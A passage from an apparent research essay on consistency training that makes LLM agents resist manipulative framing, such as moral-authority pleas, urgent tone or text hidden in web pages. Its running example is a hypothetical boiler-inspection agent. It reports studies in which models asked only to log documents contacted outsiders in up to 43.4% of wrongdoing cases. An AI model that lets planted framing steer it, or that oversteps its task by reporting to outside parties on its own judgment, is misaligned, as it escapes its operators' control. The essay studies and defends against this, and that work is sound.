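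The sentence should also appear in different places, such as the user's message, a comment inside the inspection spreadsheet, and an email that the agent finds with a search tool. Training may not work equally well in all of them. In *Consistency Training Suppresses Cue Following Without Teaching Cue Selectivity* (2026), the proportional drop in cue-following after RMCT was 36 percentage points larger for cues at the front of the prompt than for cues at the end. The plain prompt can include a neutral sentence of similar length in the same place, as in Chun and Elkins's study of hardship stories, so that the comparison isolates the effect of what the sentence says.

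Combining three kinds of framing, two directions and three places gives 18 framed prompts for each case, plus the plain prompt. At the 128 runs per prompt that Imran and colleagues used for RMCT, each case would need 2,432 runs, each with many steps. A developer would probably pick a few of the framed prompts at random for each case and use the saved runs to cover more cases.

### Checking that a rewrite adds no facts

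A language model can write most of these versions, but it may add new information while changing the tone. *Stability Regimes for Framing-Sensitive Fine-Tuning in Language Models* (De Lima, Liu and Yang, 2026) used a second model to check for changes in meaning when building a large set of reworded claims for simulating how people fall for misinformation. The first model restated 191,817 factual claims in five tones and was instructed not to add facts, evidence, sources or dates. The second model wrote a short explanation of whether the main assertion had changed, then passed or failed the rewrite. About 8% of the rewrites failed.

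Checking only that a rewritten message keeps the main assertion is too loose for the boiler case. One original claim is that the guitarist Stevie Ray Vaughan was born in Dallas, Texas. The sample emotional version is "Texas is the birthplace of the legendary blues guitarist Stevie Ray Vaughan", which drops the city and adds his profession and fame. A similar error in rewriting an inspection message could drop the restart time or add that the boiler is old, and either could reasonably change what an agent does.

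A stricter checker would list every factual claim in both versions and fail the pair if either made a claim the other didn't. The developer could then show each version to separate readers and ask them how many reports are missing, when the boiler restarts, and whether the writer knows of any other problem. If readers of the framed version answer differently, the rewrite has changed the facts or implied new ones.

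Moral language would often change what the writer seems to know, because people assume that someone who talks about ethics has seen something bad. De Lima and colleagues left moralising out of their five tones because it usually requires extra implications. One remedy is for the writer to say in every version, including the plain one, that they have seen only the schedule and the folder. The agent then learns nothing from the writer's alarm that it can't find out for itself.

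### Matching actions over a whole run

If the agent only had to write a short answer, BCT could use its response to the plain prompt as the target. A long run is harder to copy because the agent can reasonably open either the schedule or the reports first. Once it departs from the saved run, the saved text refers to files it hasn't opened and replies it never received.

Consistency training should make the agent choose each action with the same probability under the framed prompt as under the plain one. *How Consistent Are LLM Agents?* (2026) describes a run as a sequence of tool calls, each with a tool name and arguments, followed by a final message. It hypothesizes that agents repeat the sequence of tools more reliably than the arguments. For intervention decisions the arguments can matter more, because an agent can use the same email tool to write to the operations manager or to the regulator.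 Any method of classifying runs therefore has to check who the email was addressed to.

Small differences in an agent's behavior also add up over a run. Agents that start from an identical state can diverge as they work, and *Recursive Semantic Divergence for LLM Agent Consistency* (Abichandani, Chong and colleagues, 2026) proposes a measure that estimates at each turn how far future runs will diverge. If the boiler agent makes 20 decisions in a run and has a 0.25% chance of emailing an outsider at each one, it will email an outsider in about 5% of runs. If a cue raises the chance to 2.5% per decision, that share rises to about 40%. A tester who looked only at single decisions would see a difference of just over two percentage points.

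A method from research on tool use could catch such small shifts, because it reads the model's probabilities directly and doesn't have to count rare events. Tajdini, Kaur and Qi (2026), in *One Task, Many Interfaces*, trained agents to choose the same tools when the tools have new names or a new order. At each point where the agent picks a tool, they compare the probabilities of all the available tools under the two presentations and penalise the difference. The comparison works in two ways:

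- Rescoring keeps one saved response fixed, changes the tool names in it, and reads off the probabilities at each decision. It requires no new runs.
- Rollout comparison lets the agent respond separately to each presentation and compares the average probabilities, which leaves it free to reason differently.

To rescore the boiler agent, the developer would take a saved plain run, insert the sentence about ethical beings, and check at every step whether an outside email had become more likely. The method ignores a tool call's arguments, including the recipient, so the developer would have to provide separate tools for emailing colleagues and emailing outsiders.

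In the tool-use experiments, the varied training data improved accuracy more than the penalty did. On changes that training had not covered, a small Qwen model trained with ordinary reinforcement learning chose and filled in the correct call 40.6% of the time. Hiding the tool names behind neutral labels raised this to 49.5%, training on altered tool lists raised it to 54.2%, and the penalty raised it to 56.1%. Most of the tests were single-turn, and Tajdini and colleagues ran each configuration only once, so the benefit for long runs is uncertain.

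### A worked example of rate matching

RMCT needs only a count of what happened in each run, which makes it the simplest option for long tasks. Suppose the agent makes an outside report in 1 of 20 plain runs and in 8 of 20 runs with a moral-authority passage. The rates are 5% and 40%, and the framing effect is 35 percentage points. The rewards for the framed runs are

outside report: −0.35 × (1 − 0.40) = −0.21

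no outside report: −0.35 × (0 − 0.40) = +0.14

The eight penalties and the twelve rewards add up to zero, so training shifts probability away from outside reports and toward everything else.

"Everything else" is a problem, because it includes locking the summary and altering the boiler's status. An agent could stop emailing the regulator and start blocking the work, and these rewards would count that as success. The multi-action version of RMCT from Imran and colleagues deals with this. With pₖ for the framed rate of action k, qₖ for its plain rate, and Tₖ equal to 1 if the run ended in that action and 0 otherwise, the reward for a run is

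r = −Σₖ (pₖ − qₖ)(Tₖ − pₖ)

Suppose the agent asked the manager a question in 10 of the other 19 plain runs and messaged the safety officer in 9, and that in the other 12 framed runs it asked the manager a question in 3 and messaged the safety officer in 9.

| Action | Plain runs | Framed runs | Reward, outside reports only | Reward, all actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ask the manager | 10 | 3 | +0.14 | +0.44 |
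| Write to the safety officer | 9 | 9 | +0.14 | +0.09 |
| Report outside | 1 | 8 | −0.21 | −0.26 |

The full version pushes the agent mainly toward asking the manager, the action the passage had displaced. A run that locked the summary would receive less reward than one that asked the manager, because no plain run locked the summary.

This formula treats all changes of action as equally large. Imran and colleagues also describe a version for outcomes on a continuous scale, which compares the share of runs at or below every possible threshold. This version would also suit intervention decisions, ordered from carrying on to blocking the work. A shift from asking the manager to emailing the regulator crosses several thresholds, so it would receive a larger penalty than a shift from asking to refusing.

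### What 20 runs can show

Twenty runs per prompt give only a rough idea of either rate. The 95% confidence interval is about 1% to 24% for the plain prompt and 22% to 61% for the framed one. The interval for the framing effect, which is the difference between the two rates, is about 9 to 57 percentage points. The passage almost certainly has some influence, but it could change a small share of decisions or most of them. With 128 runs per prompt and the same rates, the interval for the effect would narrow to about 25 to 44 points.

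Chun and Elkins calculate that 20 runs per condition have an 80% chance of detecting an effect with a Cohen's h of about 0.92. A rise from 5% to 40% is almost exactly that size, so even this large effect is at the limit of what 20 runs can reliably detect. Their own study could detect much smaller effects because it pooled thousands of responses across cases and models.

Noise in the measured plain rate does more harm in training than in testing, because training uses that rate as its target. An agent with a true plain rate of 5% will make no outside reports in 36% of 20-run batches. In those batches the target is zero, so training pushes the agent toward never reporting outside, whatever the files contain. With 128 runs per batch, this happens in about one batch in 700.

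The learning algorithm, GRPO, makes the problem worse because it divides the rewards by their spread before updating the model. In the two-outcome version, every reward is proportional to the gap between the rates, so the division removes the gap's size but keeps its direction. A 5-point gap that arose by chance can then change the model about as much as a real 35-point gap.

### Why an agent that never intervenes passes

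An agent that never intervenes makes 0 outside reports in 20 plain runs and 0 in 20 framed runs. Its framing effect and all its RMCT rewards are zero, so training has nothing to correct. Pres and colleagues warn more generally that a model can satisfy a consistency measure by becoming so cautious that it never contradicts itself.

The training set therefore needs pairs in which the facts change and the framing does not. One version could add a note in which the inspector admits that he skipped both visits, and another could add a fuel log showing that the boiler stood cold all spring. *Machine Behavior in Relational Moral Dilemmas* (2026) uses a similar design for whistleblowing questions. It varies the severity of the crime and the closeness of the relationship separately, and words each prompt in several ways.

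The developer can then report two numbers side by side. The percentages in this hypothetical table show how often an agent alerts anyone other than the operations manager.

| Agent | Missing reports, plain | Missing reports, moral passage | Inspector's admission, plain | Framing effect | Response to evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never alerts anyone | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0 | 0 |
| Always alerts someone | 100% | 100% | 100% | 0 | 0 |
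| Follows tone and facts | 10% | 60% | 80% | 50 | 70 |
| Follows facts only | 10% | 10% | 80% | 0 | 70 |

If the developer measured only the framing effect, the first two agents would rank the same as the last. The developer should also test the admission in combination with each framing, since an agent might read the files carefully when the message is calm but not when someone pleads with it.

A single measure can mislead for moral dilemmas too. De Kuthy Meurers and colleagues gave a model four example verdicts, which made it steadier under reordering. But the examples also led it to declare 32 of 587 clear-cut cases impossible to resolve, up from 5 without them.

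Changed-fact pairs need a separate training signal, because training the agent to alert at the same rate in both versions would teach it to ignore the inspector's admission. The simplest signal is a reward for the right action in cases where the evidence makes clear what that action is. Pres and colleagues describe an alternative called equivariance, in which a change to the input should produce a corresponding change in the output. For the boiler agent, the rule could be that stronger evidence of danger must never lower the alert rate. A developer could apply this rule without choosing an exact rate.

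### Counterfactual pairs before language-model agents

Both kinds of pair come from earlier work on text classifiers. In *Learning the Difference That Makes a Difference with Counterfactually-Augmented Data*, Kaushik, Hovy and Lipton (2020) asked people to edit film reviews, changing only what was needed to reverse the verdict. Classifiers trained on the original reviews did badly on the edited ones, partly because they relied on incidental features such as the film's genre. Training on both sets made them less sensitive to such features. Adding the inspector's admission to an otherwise identical folder is the same kind of edit.

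Veitch, D'Amour and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual Invariance to Spurious Correlations*, supplied the theory for pairs in which the answer should stay the same. Let Z be something that should not affect a prediction, such as tone, and let X(z) be the text as it would have been if Z had taken the value z and nothing else had changed. Counterfactual invariance extends the earlier definition of invariance to any such irrelevant feature. It requires the output of a predictor f to stay the same when only Z changes:

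f(X(z)) = f(X(z′))

for all values z and z′. Such a predictor uses only the part of the text that Z doesn't influence. Under certain conditions, the invariant predictor that does best on the training data is also the best invariant predictor in a new setting where the link between Z and the right answer has changed. A company would want this if alarmed messages were mostly sincere in its old records but became mostly manipulative once people learned that an agent was reading them.

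The theory also gives a reason to use written pairs. Suppose a developer had only old emails and tried to make the agent ignore tone by training it to report equally often on alarmed and calm ones. Real danger makes people write in alarm, so the alarmed emails would include more of the serious cases, and the agent would have to ignore some of that danger to even out the rates. Veitch and colleagues show that when the right answer influences the text in this way, the developer should compare cases that have the same right answer. Written pairs state the same facts by design, so the developer doesn't have to guess what caused the alarm.

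Later work on agents suggests that training on examples of meaningful differences is at least as valuable as the consistency penalty. Tajdini and colleagues gave every tool in their training lists a near-copy with a worse description, such as "deprecated", so the agent had to read the descriptions to choose correctly. They tested an agent on tools that differed only in stated cost or speed. Removing the near-copies from training lowered its accuracy from 53.6% to 48.1%, while removing the consistency penalty lowered it to 51.7%.

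### Political Consistency Training

In *Reducing Political Manipulation with Consistency Training*, Phan, Kim and colleagues (2026) applied reinforcement learning to paired prompts with open-ended answers, and they also needed two measures. They test a model by asking it to argue for and against matched subjects from opposite sides of US politics, such as socialism and capitalism. A frontier model might criticise one religion at length and decline to criticise another, and neither answer would look biased by itself.

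Sentiment Consistency measures whether the two answers treat their subjects alike. A judge model checks both for 38 techniques, such as selective quotation or caveats on one side only. Helpfulness Consistency measures whether each answer does what the user asked. A model that hedges everything, the political counterpart of an agent that never intervenes, scores well on the first measure and badly on the second. A model that argues whatever the prompt invites does the opposite.

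Political Consistency Training (PCT) uses about 500 prompts for each measure. On the sentiment prompts, a judge rates each answer from 1 to 5 by where it falls between a left-leaning and a right-leaning sample answer written in advance. A rating of 3 gets the most credit. The reward is this credit times a helpfulness score, so a balanced answer that avoids the question gets little reward. On the other prompts, the reward depends only on helpfulness.

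| Model | Sentiment Consistency | Helpfulness Consistency |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B before training | 20.9% | 51.6% |
| Qwen3-14B after PCT | 61.5% | 95.1% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 47.4% | 87.6% |
| GPT-5.5 | 38.0% | 76.3% |

The trained model beat every frontier model in the comparison on both measures. Gemini 3.1 Pro was the judge during training and GPT-5.5 during testing, which makes it less likely that the model had only learned to score well with one judge. Training also raised the model's score from 82% to 98% on a separate test of even-handedness with different prompts. Prompting alone was less successful. Prompting Claude models with Anthropic's published instructions on even-handedness raised their Sentiment Consistency but lowered their Helpfulness Consistency by about the same amount.

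These results show that reinforcement learning can make long, free-form answers more even-handed without making them evasive, but every test was a single exchange with no tools, so they don't show that it would work for agents. Unlike RMCT, PCT compares each answer during training with the two prepared samples rather than with the model's answer to the opposite prompt. A version for the boiler agent could use one alarmist response and one complacent one as samples and reward the agent for responses that fall between them. But Phan and colleagues note that if the samples are lopsided, the model learns to treat their lopsided midpoint as balanced. For example, if the "complacent" sample already included writing to the safety officer, the agent would learn to treat an even stronger response as moderate.

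### Who decides the correct action on the plain prompt?

BCT and RMCT don't use sample answers. Their standard is the model's own behaviour without manipulative framing. Somebody still has to decide whether this behaviour is good enough to copy, and the evidence suggests that developers should not assume it is. In *ToolAlignBench* (2026), models whose only task was to log documents internally contacted outsiders in up to 43.4% of cases involving wrongdoing. Consistency training would preserve that rate under every framing. The rate also depends on earlier training. Whistleblowing fell by up to 99% when models were edited to remove their tendency to refuse requests.

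Models also differ in how readily they hand a decision to a person. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju told eight models how accurate a prediction was likely to be and measured the accuracy at which each model was equally likely to act and to escalate. This threshold was 53% for GPT-5-mini and 91% for the smaller GPT-5-nano. Llama 3.3 70B was so cautious that its estimated threshold exceeded 100%. If a company trained each of these models to match its own behaviour on plainly worded prompts, the resulting agents would be consistent but would still escalate at very different thresholds.

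An explicit rule is one alternative. If c is the cost of a person's time and w the cost of a wrong action, the rule that minimises expected cost is to escalate whenever the chance of being right is below

1 − c/w

If a wrong decision about the boiler would be 50 times as bad as bothering the manager with a question, the agent should ask unless it is at least 98% sure. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju fine-tuned Qwen3.5-9B on worked calculations of this kind. The model then chose correctly in all but one test case, including on a type of task left out of training. But the prompts stated the likely accuracy, which inspection records don't. When the researchers removed that figure, the model used a made-up one and chose correctly about 84% of the time.

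The rule also leaves the hardest choice to people, who must decide how to weigh an unnecessary report against a missed danger. An operations manager might count the embarrassment of the report, while a worker who stands next to the boiler would care more about the danger. The manager may also be the person who skipped the inspections. For these reasons, the team that runs the boiler should not be the only one to approve the plain-prompt targets. The company's safety officer and someone who represents the workers could also review them before training makes those decisions harder to change.

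## When does framing carry real information?

In the training pairs described above, the writer says in every version that they have seen only the schedule and the folder, so the agent learns nothing new from their alarm. Real messages rarely include such a statement. Someone who writes about a boiler in capital letters may have heard it making a strange noise, and an agent that had learned to ignore the capitals would miss that clue. Decision theorists debated whether a rational person should ignore framing long before language models were trained to ignore it.

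### The case for invariance

The standard case for invariance comes from the psychologists Tversky and Kahneman in *Rational Choice and the Framing of Decisions* (1986). Invariance is the principle that different descriptions of the same choice should lead to the same preference. Theorists had already dropped other principles of rational choice after seeing how often people violate them, but Tversky and Kahneman consider invariance too basic to drop, even though people violate it too.

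One example is a study of how people choose between treatments for lung cancer. Some respondents read that of 100 people who have surgery, 90 survive the operation and recovery, 68 are alive after one year and 34 after five. Of 100 who have radiation therapy, all survive the treatment, 77 are alive after one year and 22 after five. In this group, 18% preferred radiation. Other respondents read the same figures as deaths, and a much larger share chose radiation. The change in wording affected experienced physicians no less than patients.

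Another example shows that inconsistent choices can lose money. Tversky and Kahneman gave 150 people two choices at once. One was between a sure gain of $240 and a 25% chance of gaining $1,000, and the other was between a sure loss of $750 and a 75% chance of losing $1,000. Most people (73%) took the sure gain and gambled on the loss, which together give a 25% chance of winning $240 and a 75% chance of losing $760. Only 3% gambled on the gain and took the sure loss, which together give a 25% chance of winning $250 and a 75% chance of losing $750. This second pair is $10 better in both outcomes, and people always chose it when they saw the combined odds.

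Tversky and Kahneman treat two descriptions as equivalent if the decision-maker would, on reflection, see them as the same problem. The choice should then be the same even when the person has not reflected. By this standard, the boiler agent should act the same way on a calm message and a pleading one if it would agree on reflection that both describe the same case.

### What a speaker's choice of words gives away

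*Information leakage from logically equivalent frames* (Sher and McKenzie, 2006) responds that this idea of equivalence is incomplete. A listener learns what the speaker said and that the speaker chose to say it that way. If people's choice of words depends on what they know, that choice is evidence of what they know.

*Framing effects and rationality* (Sher and McKenzie, 2008) describes an experiment on how speakers choose what to mention. Participants rolled a six-sided die six times and described the result. Some had a die with one black side and five white sides, and others had the reverse. The researchers had secretly weighted some dice towards the rarer colour and others towards the more common one. When black and white each came up three times, 83% of participants whose die had one black side reported the number of blacks, compared with 36% of those whose die had five. Three blacks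 are a lot for a die with one black side, and people tend to mention whatever is more frequent than they expected.

Suppose a listener knows that six rolls came up three black and three white, and thinks the two dice equally likely. If they hear "black three out of six times", they should raise the chance that the die has one black side from 50% to 0.83/(0.83 + 0.36), or about 70%. If they hear "white three out of six times", which describes the same rolls, they should instead lower it to about 21%.

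Listeners respond to such hints. In other experiments, researchers gave participants a full glass and an empty one, and asked them to pour water from one to the other and then hand over either "a half-full cup" or "a half-empty cup". Participants handed over the glass that had started out full more often when asked for a half-empty cup. A follow-up questionnaire showed that they had not guessed the experiment's purpose.

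Sher and McKenzie conclude that two descriptions need to lead to the same decision only if they are information equivalent, meaning that the speaker's choice between them reveals nothing relevant to that decision. Logical equivalence, where each statement is true exactly when the other is, isn't enough. For example, a patient who hears a treatment's mortality rate instead of its survival rate has some reason to suspect that mortality is unusually high.

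The idea that a choice of frame conveys information is a good defense of framing effects in descriptions of a single proportion, such as a survival rate. For choices between a sure outcome and a gamble, Sher and McKenzie write that they do not know how much relevant information the framing conveys. The idea also does not justify choosing a pair of bets that is $10 worse in both outcomes.

The argument also makes some results on language models harder to interpret. In the experiment by Zhang and colleagues, models often moved from "uncertain" to "no" when the prompt gave the chance of failure instead of the chance of success. The models may have inferred that someone who mentions failure is worried about it. Holmes, Wu and colleagues (2026) compare two explanations for a similar effect with ground beef. The traditional explanation is that "75% lean" simply has nicer associations than "25%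 fat". The alternative is that each phrase is a hint about how the beef compares with ordinary beef, and listeners sensibly use it. A test that counts every changed answer as a mistake cannot distinguish these explanations.

In *Description invariance*, Fisher (2023) describes a shop assistant who asks a customer to rate the fit of a dress, calling it either "the yellow one" or "the Givenchy one". The designer's name reveals nothing about how well the dress fits, so a customer who rates the fit higher on hearing it is being a snob. Fisher's version of description invariance allows different evaluations only if the descriptions, as the person understands them, might refer to things that differ in a relevant way. An agent would make the same mistake as the customer if it took missing inspection reports more seriously because the email about them quoted a famous philosopher.

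Fisher also doubts that reflecting on both framings is a fair test of whether someone's first reading was reasonable. Someone who reads only that a basketball player "made 40% of his shots" may take it to mean at least 40%, but the same words more naturally mean exactly 40% when they appear next to "missed 60%". The comparison may therefore change how the person understands the words. Fisher calls this proposal speculative, but it gives developers a reason not to assume that an agent's judgment is correct just because the agent saw both versions of a message.

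### Frames that bring out different reasons

In the cases so far, framing matters because it gives the listener new information. Bermúdez (2022) argues in *Against extensionality* that framing can rationally matter even when the decision-maker knows that two descriptions fit the same outcome. His main example is Agamemnon, the Greek commander who must sacrifice his daughter to the goddess Artemis before his fleet can sail. Agamemnon prefers following Artemis's will to failing his ships and people, but prefers failing them to murdering his daughter, even though he knows that following Artemis's will and murdering his daughter are the same act.

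Bermúdez calls such preferences quasi-cyclical and thinks they can be rational when several values are at stake and no single one covers the whole case. Each description brings out a reason that the other hides. He does not defend the usual laboratory effects, in which people typically fail to notice that two descriptions are equivalent and change their minds when someone points it out.

The boiler agent's options can also have two honest descriptions. Emailing the regulator may protect the people who work beside the boiler, and it may also go behind the back of a manager who has not yet had a chance to explain. An agent that considered only one of these descriptions would miss an important reason for or against sending the email.

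Lau, in *Ceteris paribus preferences, rational framing effects, and the extensionality principle*, objects that Agamemnon's two preferences hold only when all else is equal. Someone who prefers coffee to tea can still choose tea when the coffee is watery and overpriced. Once Agamemnon has taken everything into account, how he describes the sacrifice should make no difference. In another of Bermúdez's examples, a person resists a temptation by thinking of the later reward as a victory over it. Lau similarly replies that if the victory has value, the person should have counted it from the start.

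Sher and McKenzie, in *Incomplete Preferences and Rational Framing Effects*, defend Bermúdez's conclusion on different grounds. They doubt the assumption behind invariance that a rational person can rank any two options or judge them exactly equal. They cite Jean-Paul Sartre's story of a young man torn between supporting his mother and fighting the Nazis. If neither choice ranks above the other, he could choose differently under different descriptions without ever choosing something worse. They add that the leading formal models don't specify which ways of reconciling conflicting values are rational.

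Even if this is right, it gives little reason to let an agent follow whatever framing it receives. The young man chooses how to think about his own dilemma, but the sender of an email chooses the framing for the agent. Even if asking the manager and writing to the safety officer were equally defensible, the sender could still decide which one the agent did. An agent that took Bermúdez's advice seriously would supply the missing description itself. It would consider the report both as protection and as a breach of trust, so it would have the same reasons to weigh whichever description the sender used, and it should reach the same decision.

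### What urgency, distress and moral authority can show

Urgent framing can show that delay would be harmful, for instance when the writer can see the boiler and the agent can't. Distress can show that someone is already being harmed, or that the writer fears harm. An appeal to moral authority can show that a responsible person has considered the matter and reached a judgement.

Moral authority is the least uniform of the three. "As the engineer who signs off this boiler, I cannot in good conscience let it run" refers to someone who should know about boilers and whom the agent could contact. "Any ethical being would report this" identifies no such person, though it still shows what the writer thinks. Sher and McKenzie found that people's general opinions affect how they describe things. They asked participants to describe a research team by its success rate or its failure rate. The rates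 were the same for an outstanding team and an incompetent one, but participants were much more likely to mention successes when the team was outstanding. But an opinion is useful to a listener only if the person who holds it had some basis for it.

Framing helps the agent judge the danger only if it adds something to the facts the agent already has. Let D mean that the boiler is really dangerous, and let x be the facts and n the framing, as in the definition of invariance. The framing adds nothing about the danger when

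P(D | x, n) = P(D | x)

for every n. This holds if the writer's tone depends only on facts that the agent also has, as it would for a clerk who has seen nothing except the folder. It fails for an operator who stands next to the boiler every day and doesn't write down everything they notice. An agent that ignores tone loses nothing with the clerk but may lose a warning from the operator.

### How much an urgent message should count

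A hypothetical example shows how large the loss could be. Suppose that 10% of gaps in the inspection records involve real danger. People send urgent messages in 60% of the dangerous cases and 5% of the harmless ones. By Bayes' rule, which gives the probability of a cause once its sign has appeared, the chance of danger after an urgent message is

0.6 × 0.1 / (0.6 × 0.1 + 0.05 × 0.9) = 0.06 / 0.105 ≈ 57%

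Now suppose manipulators learn that an agent is reading the messages, and they start sending urgent ones about harmless gaps. The other figures stay the same.

| Harmless cases with an urgent message | Chance of danger if the message is urgent | Chance of danger if it is calm |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 57% | 4% |
| 30% | 18% | 6% |
| 60% | 10% | 10% |

In the last row, urgent messages are equally common in dangerous and harmless cases, so the agent learns nothing from the tone and the chance of danger stays at 10%. If manipulators raised the share of harmless cases with urgent messages to 80%, an urgent message would lower the chance of danger to about 8%, because urgency would then be more common in harmless cases than in dangerous ones.

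It doesn't take many manipulators to reach the second row. If manipulators always write urgently and honest people do so in 5% of harmless cases, manipulators need to write about 26% of the messages in harmless cases for 30% of those messages to be urgent.

Whether a message's tone should change the agent's decision also depends on the action it is considering. If overlooking a real danger would be 50 times as bad as sending the safety officer a needless note, the agent should send the note whenever the chance of danger is above about 2%. Every figure in the table is higher than that, so tone should make no difference to this decision. If a needless report to the regulator were as bad as overlooking a danger, the agent should report only when the chance is above 50%. For an urgent message, the chance is that high only in the first row, where there are no manipulators. Even there, 43% of the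 reports would concern harmless gaps, so the agent should first look for more evidence if it has time.

### Who can produce the words, and at what cost

An agent can therefore be right to respond strongly to a sentence from one sender and ignore the same sentence from another. Colleagues will soon stop believing a shift supervisor who raises false alarms under their own name, but a stranger who hides an urgent sentence in a web page risks nothing. The first row of the table might describe the supervisor's messages, and the last row the stranger's.

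A company could keep urgency informative by making it risky to fake. It could offer a form for urgent safety concerns that records the sender's name and sends a copy to the safety officer. The form would have to deter liars without deterring honest people who fear retaliation. It also helps if messages include details that the agent can check. A writer who gives a pressure reading and a time risks exposure if they don't match the boiler's log. Sounding frightened carries no such risk, and moving pleas are especially easy to produce now that anyone can ask a language model to write one.

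These figures also depend on how the agent behaves. If urgent messages reliably got results, more people would send them, and a developer's old estimate of 5% would soon be wrong. If the agent ignored tone completely, manipulators would have less reason to fake urgency, and the remaining urgent messages might be more trustworthy again.

Developers' published guidance deals more directly with who may give an agent instructions. OpenAI's Model Spec sets out a Chain of Command, which gives each instruction an authority level to resolve conflicts between sources such as OpenAI itself, developers and users. In the October 2025 version, OpenAI (2025) tells models to obey users and developers except in specific categories that require refusal or a safe completion. It also recommends limiting the impact of errors by controlling side effects, expressing uncertainty and staying within bounds. For an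 agent that is 57% sure of a danger, this advice favours asking a person over taking a drastic, irreversible step.

A message's authority level can determine whether an agent should obey it, but not whether the agent should believe it. An operator's frightened email may be the best available evidence that the boiler is leaking, even if it contains no instruction the agent has to follow. The operations manager may be entitled to instruct the agent and still be wrong about the boiler.

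### What pressure reveals about the sender

Framing can reveal what its author wants even when it reveals nothing about the boiler. Sher and McKenzie tested this with a well-known problem about a disease that threatens 600 people. One programme saves 200 of them for certain, and the other is a gamble with the same expected number of survivors. Participants read a full description of both programmes, said which they preferred, and then chose words to describe them to a committee. Among those who preferred the certain programme, 81% described it in terms of lives saved, compared with 48% of those who preferred the gamble. A committee member who initially thought the two preferences equally likely should therefore raise the estimated chance that the speaker favoured the certain programme to about 63% after hearing "saved", or lower it to about 27% after hearing "die".

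People can also choose a frame on purpose. In another of these experiments, participants asked to persuade a listener to pick the certain programme were more likely to use the "saved" wording than those asked to argue for the gamble. Sher and McKenzie warn that this set-up was artificial, but a manipulator writing to an agent has much the same task.

For the boiler agent, "any ethical being would report this" is good evidence that the sender wants a report. If the agent asks for evidence that someone in the sender's position would normally have, and the sender offers none, the agent should trust the sender less. But it should not automatically do the opposite of what the sender wants. A manipulator who expected that could push for a report in order to prevent one, and a frightened employee who wrote badly would not get a fair hearing. The agent can instead check the files as it would have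 done anyway and tell the safety officer that someone is pressing for a particular outcome. BCT could make the agent less likely to tell the officer this, because it discourages any mention of the cue.

Pressure to ignore a problem can be more revealing than pressure to report one. If someone writes "any decent colleague would let this go" about two inspections missing from the records for March and April, the message is a reason to look harder at those records. People who have skipped inspections have more reason to write it than people who have misfiled the reports, although the writer may only want to spare a friend some embarrassment.

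## Does consistency training also remove useful sensitivity?

A good agent would take an alarmed message from the shift supervisor seriously and ignore the same words on a stranger's web page. That takes selectivity, the ability to resist misleading cues while still following correct ones. The basic methods of consistency training (BCT, ACT, attention matching and RMCT) don't reward selectivity, because they all give their best score to a model that behaves the same with and without the cue, whether the cue was right or wrong. The experiments that introduced these methods could not measure any resulting loss of useful sensitivity, because none of their tests included a cue for the correct answer.

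### Correct cues lose as much influence as wrong ones

In *Consistency Training Suppresses Cue Following Without Teaching Cue Selectivity*, Gupta, Zhang and Jin ran the missing test. They trained two small models, Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1-8B, with all four methods on the same 1,213 multiple-choice questions. Each question followed a user's suggestion, such as "I believe the answer is B", and the models had to answer with a single letter and no reasoning. The researchers wrote down their predictions before each experiment, and 14 of the 27 they scored were correct.

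Harmful-cue following is the share of questions on which a cue for a wrong option makes the model choose that option, among questions it answers correctly on the plain prompt. Helpful-cue following is the share on which a cue for the correct option makes the model answer correctly, among questions it gets wrong on the plain prompt. The researchers call a method selective if it lowers harmful-cue following by at least 5 percentage points and helpful-cue following by at most half as much.

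The table shows how far each rate fell, in percentage points, averaged over six wordings and four positions of the cue. A selective method would have a ratio of 0.5 or less.

| Method | Gemma: harmful / helpful | Ratio | Llama: harmful / helpful | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BCT | 30.4 / 38.4 | 1.26 | 4.1 / 14.6 | 3.55 |
| ACT | 25.2 / 30.9 | 1.23 | 18.6 / 24.7 | 1.33 |
| Attention matching | 21.2 / 28.0 | 1.32 | 17.1 / 23.2 | 1.36 |
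| RMCT | 37.7 / 41.6 | 1.10 | 38.0 / 47.3 | 1.24 |

No method came close to being selective. The ratio of 3.55 for BCT on Llama is an outlier because BCT barely reduced harmful-cue following on that model, which made the denominator very small.

Training reduced how often the models followed correct cues and wrong cues by about the same proportion. Leaving out BCT, the ratio of the proportional drop for correct cues to the drop for wrong cues is 0.87 to 1.06 on Gemma and 0.84 to 0.90 on Llama. The ratio of the absolute drops can still be above 1 because the original models followed correct cues more often, so those rates had further to fall.

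The two rates also come from different questions, since a model can only be helped on a question it gets wrong. The researchers therefore ran another comparison, using only questions that a model answered wrongly without a cue both before and after training. They put a cue before the options that pointed to either the correct answer or another wrong one. Gemma followed 62% of the correct cues before BCT and 6% afterwards, compared with 57% and 5% of the wrong cues. Across all the methods and both models, the falls for correct and wrong cues differed by at most 7 points. The researchers had not planned this comparison, but they had correctly predicted that every method would lower helpful-cue following in every training run.

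### The effect depends on where the cue is

Every training cue came before the question. Gupta, Zhang and Jin then placed the cue at different points in the prompt and measured the proportion by which each method reduced how often the model followed harmful cues. The first figure in each cell is for Gemma and the second is for Llama. A negative figure means the model followed harmful cues more often after training than before.

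| Method | Before the question | Before the options | After the options | End of the prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BCT | 95.1% / 72.0% | 88.5% / 45.5% | 40.3% / −15.2% | 18.0% / −20.7% |
| ACT | 92.0% / 92.5% | 79.1% / 69.8% | 12.7% / 9.5% | 9.3% / 7.1% |
| Attention matching | 91.2% / 92.0% | 78.4% / 66.5% | 6.4% / 7.4% | 2.5% / 5.4% |
| RMCT | 92.4% / 97.3% | 91.8% / 92.3% | 54.2% / 74.7% | 38.2% / 61.5% |

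Only RMCT on Llama kept most of its effect when the cue came after the options. RMCT's fairly good result on Gemma is inflated because the model had developed a tendency to answer D, which it chose on 54% of the plain test questions. A model that keeps answering D appears to resist every cue for another letter. Under a stricter count that corrects for this, RMCT on Gemma removed only 18% of harmful-cue following when the cue came just after the options and 10% when it came at the end.

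Cues after the options are stronger to begin with, but the pattern holds even among cues that the original Llama followed at similar rates. For these, ACT removed 82% of harmful-cue following when the cue came before the options and 17% when it came after. New wordings made little difference when the cue came early, so the models seem to have learned to ignore a position in the prompt more than a particular phrase.

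A boiler agent trained this way might ignore a real warning in the first line of an email and still give in to a plea in the last line. Training with cues in all four positions partly fixes this. For BCT, it raised the reduction for cues at the end of the prompt to 93% on Gemma and 55% on Llama, but on Llama it roughly halved the reduction for cues before the question. On Gemma, it also lowered helpful-cue following by 66.8 points, compared with 38.4 for ordinary BCT.

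### Other kinds of cue

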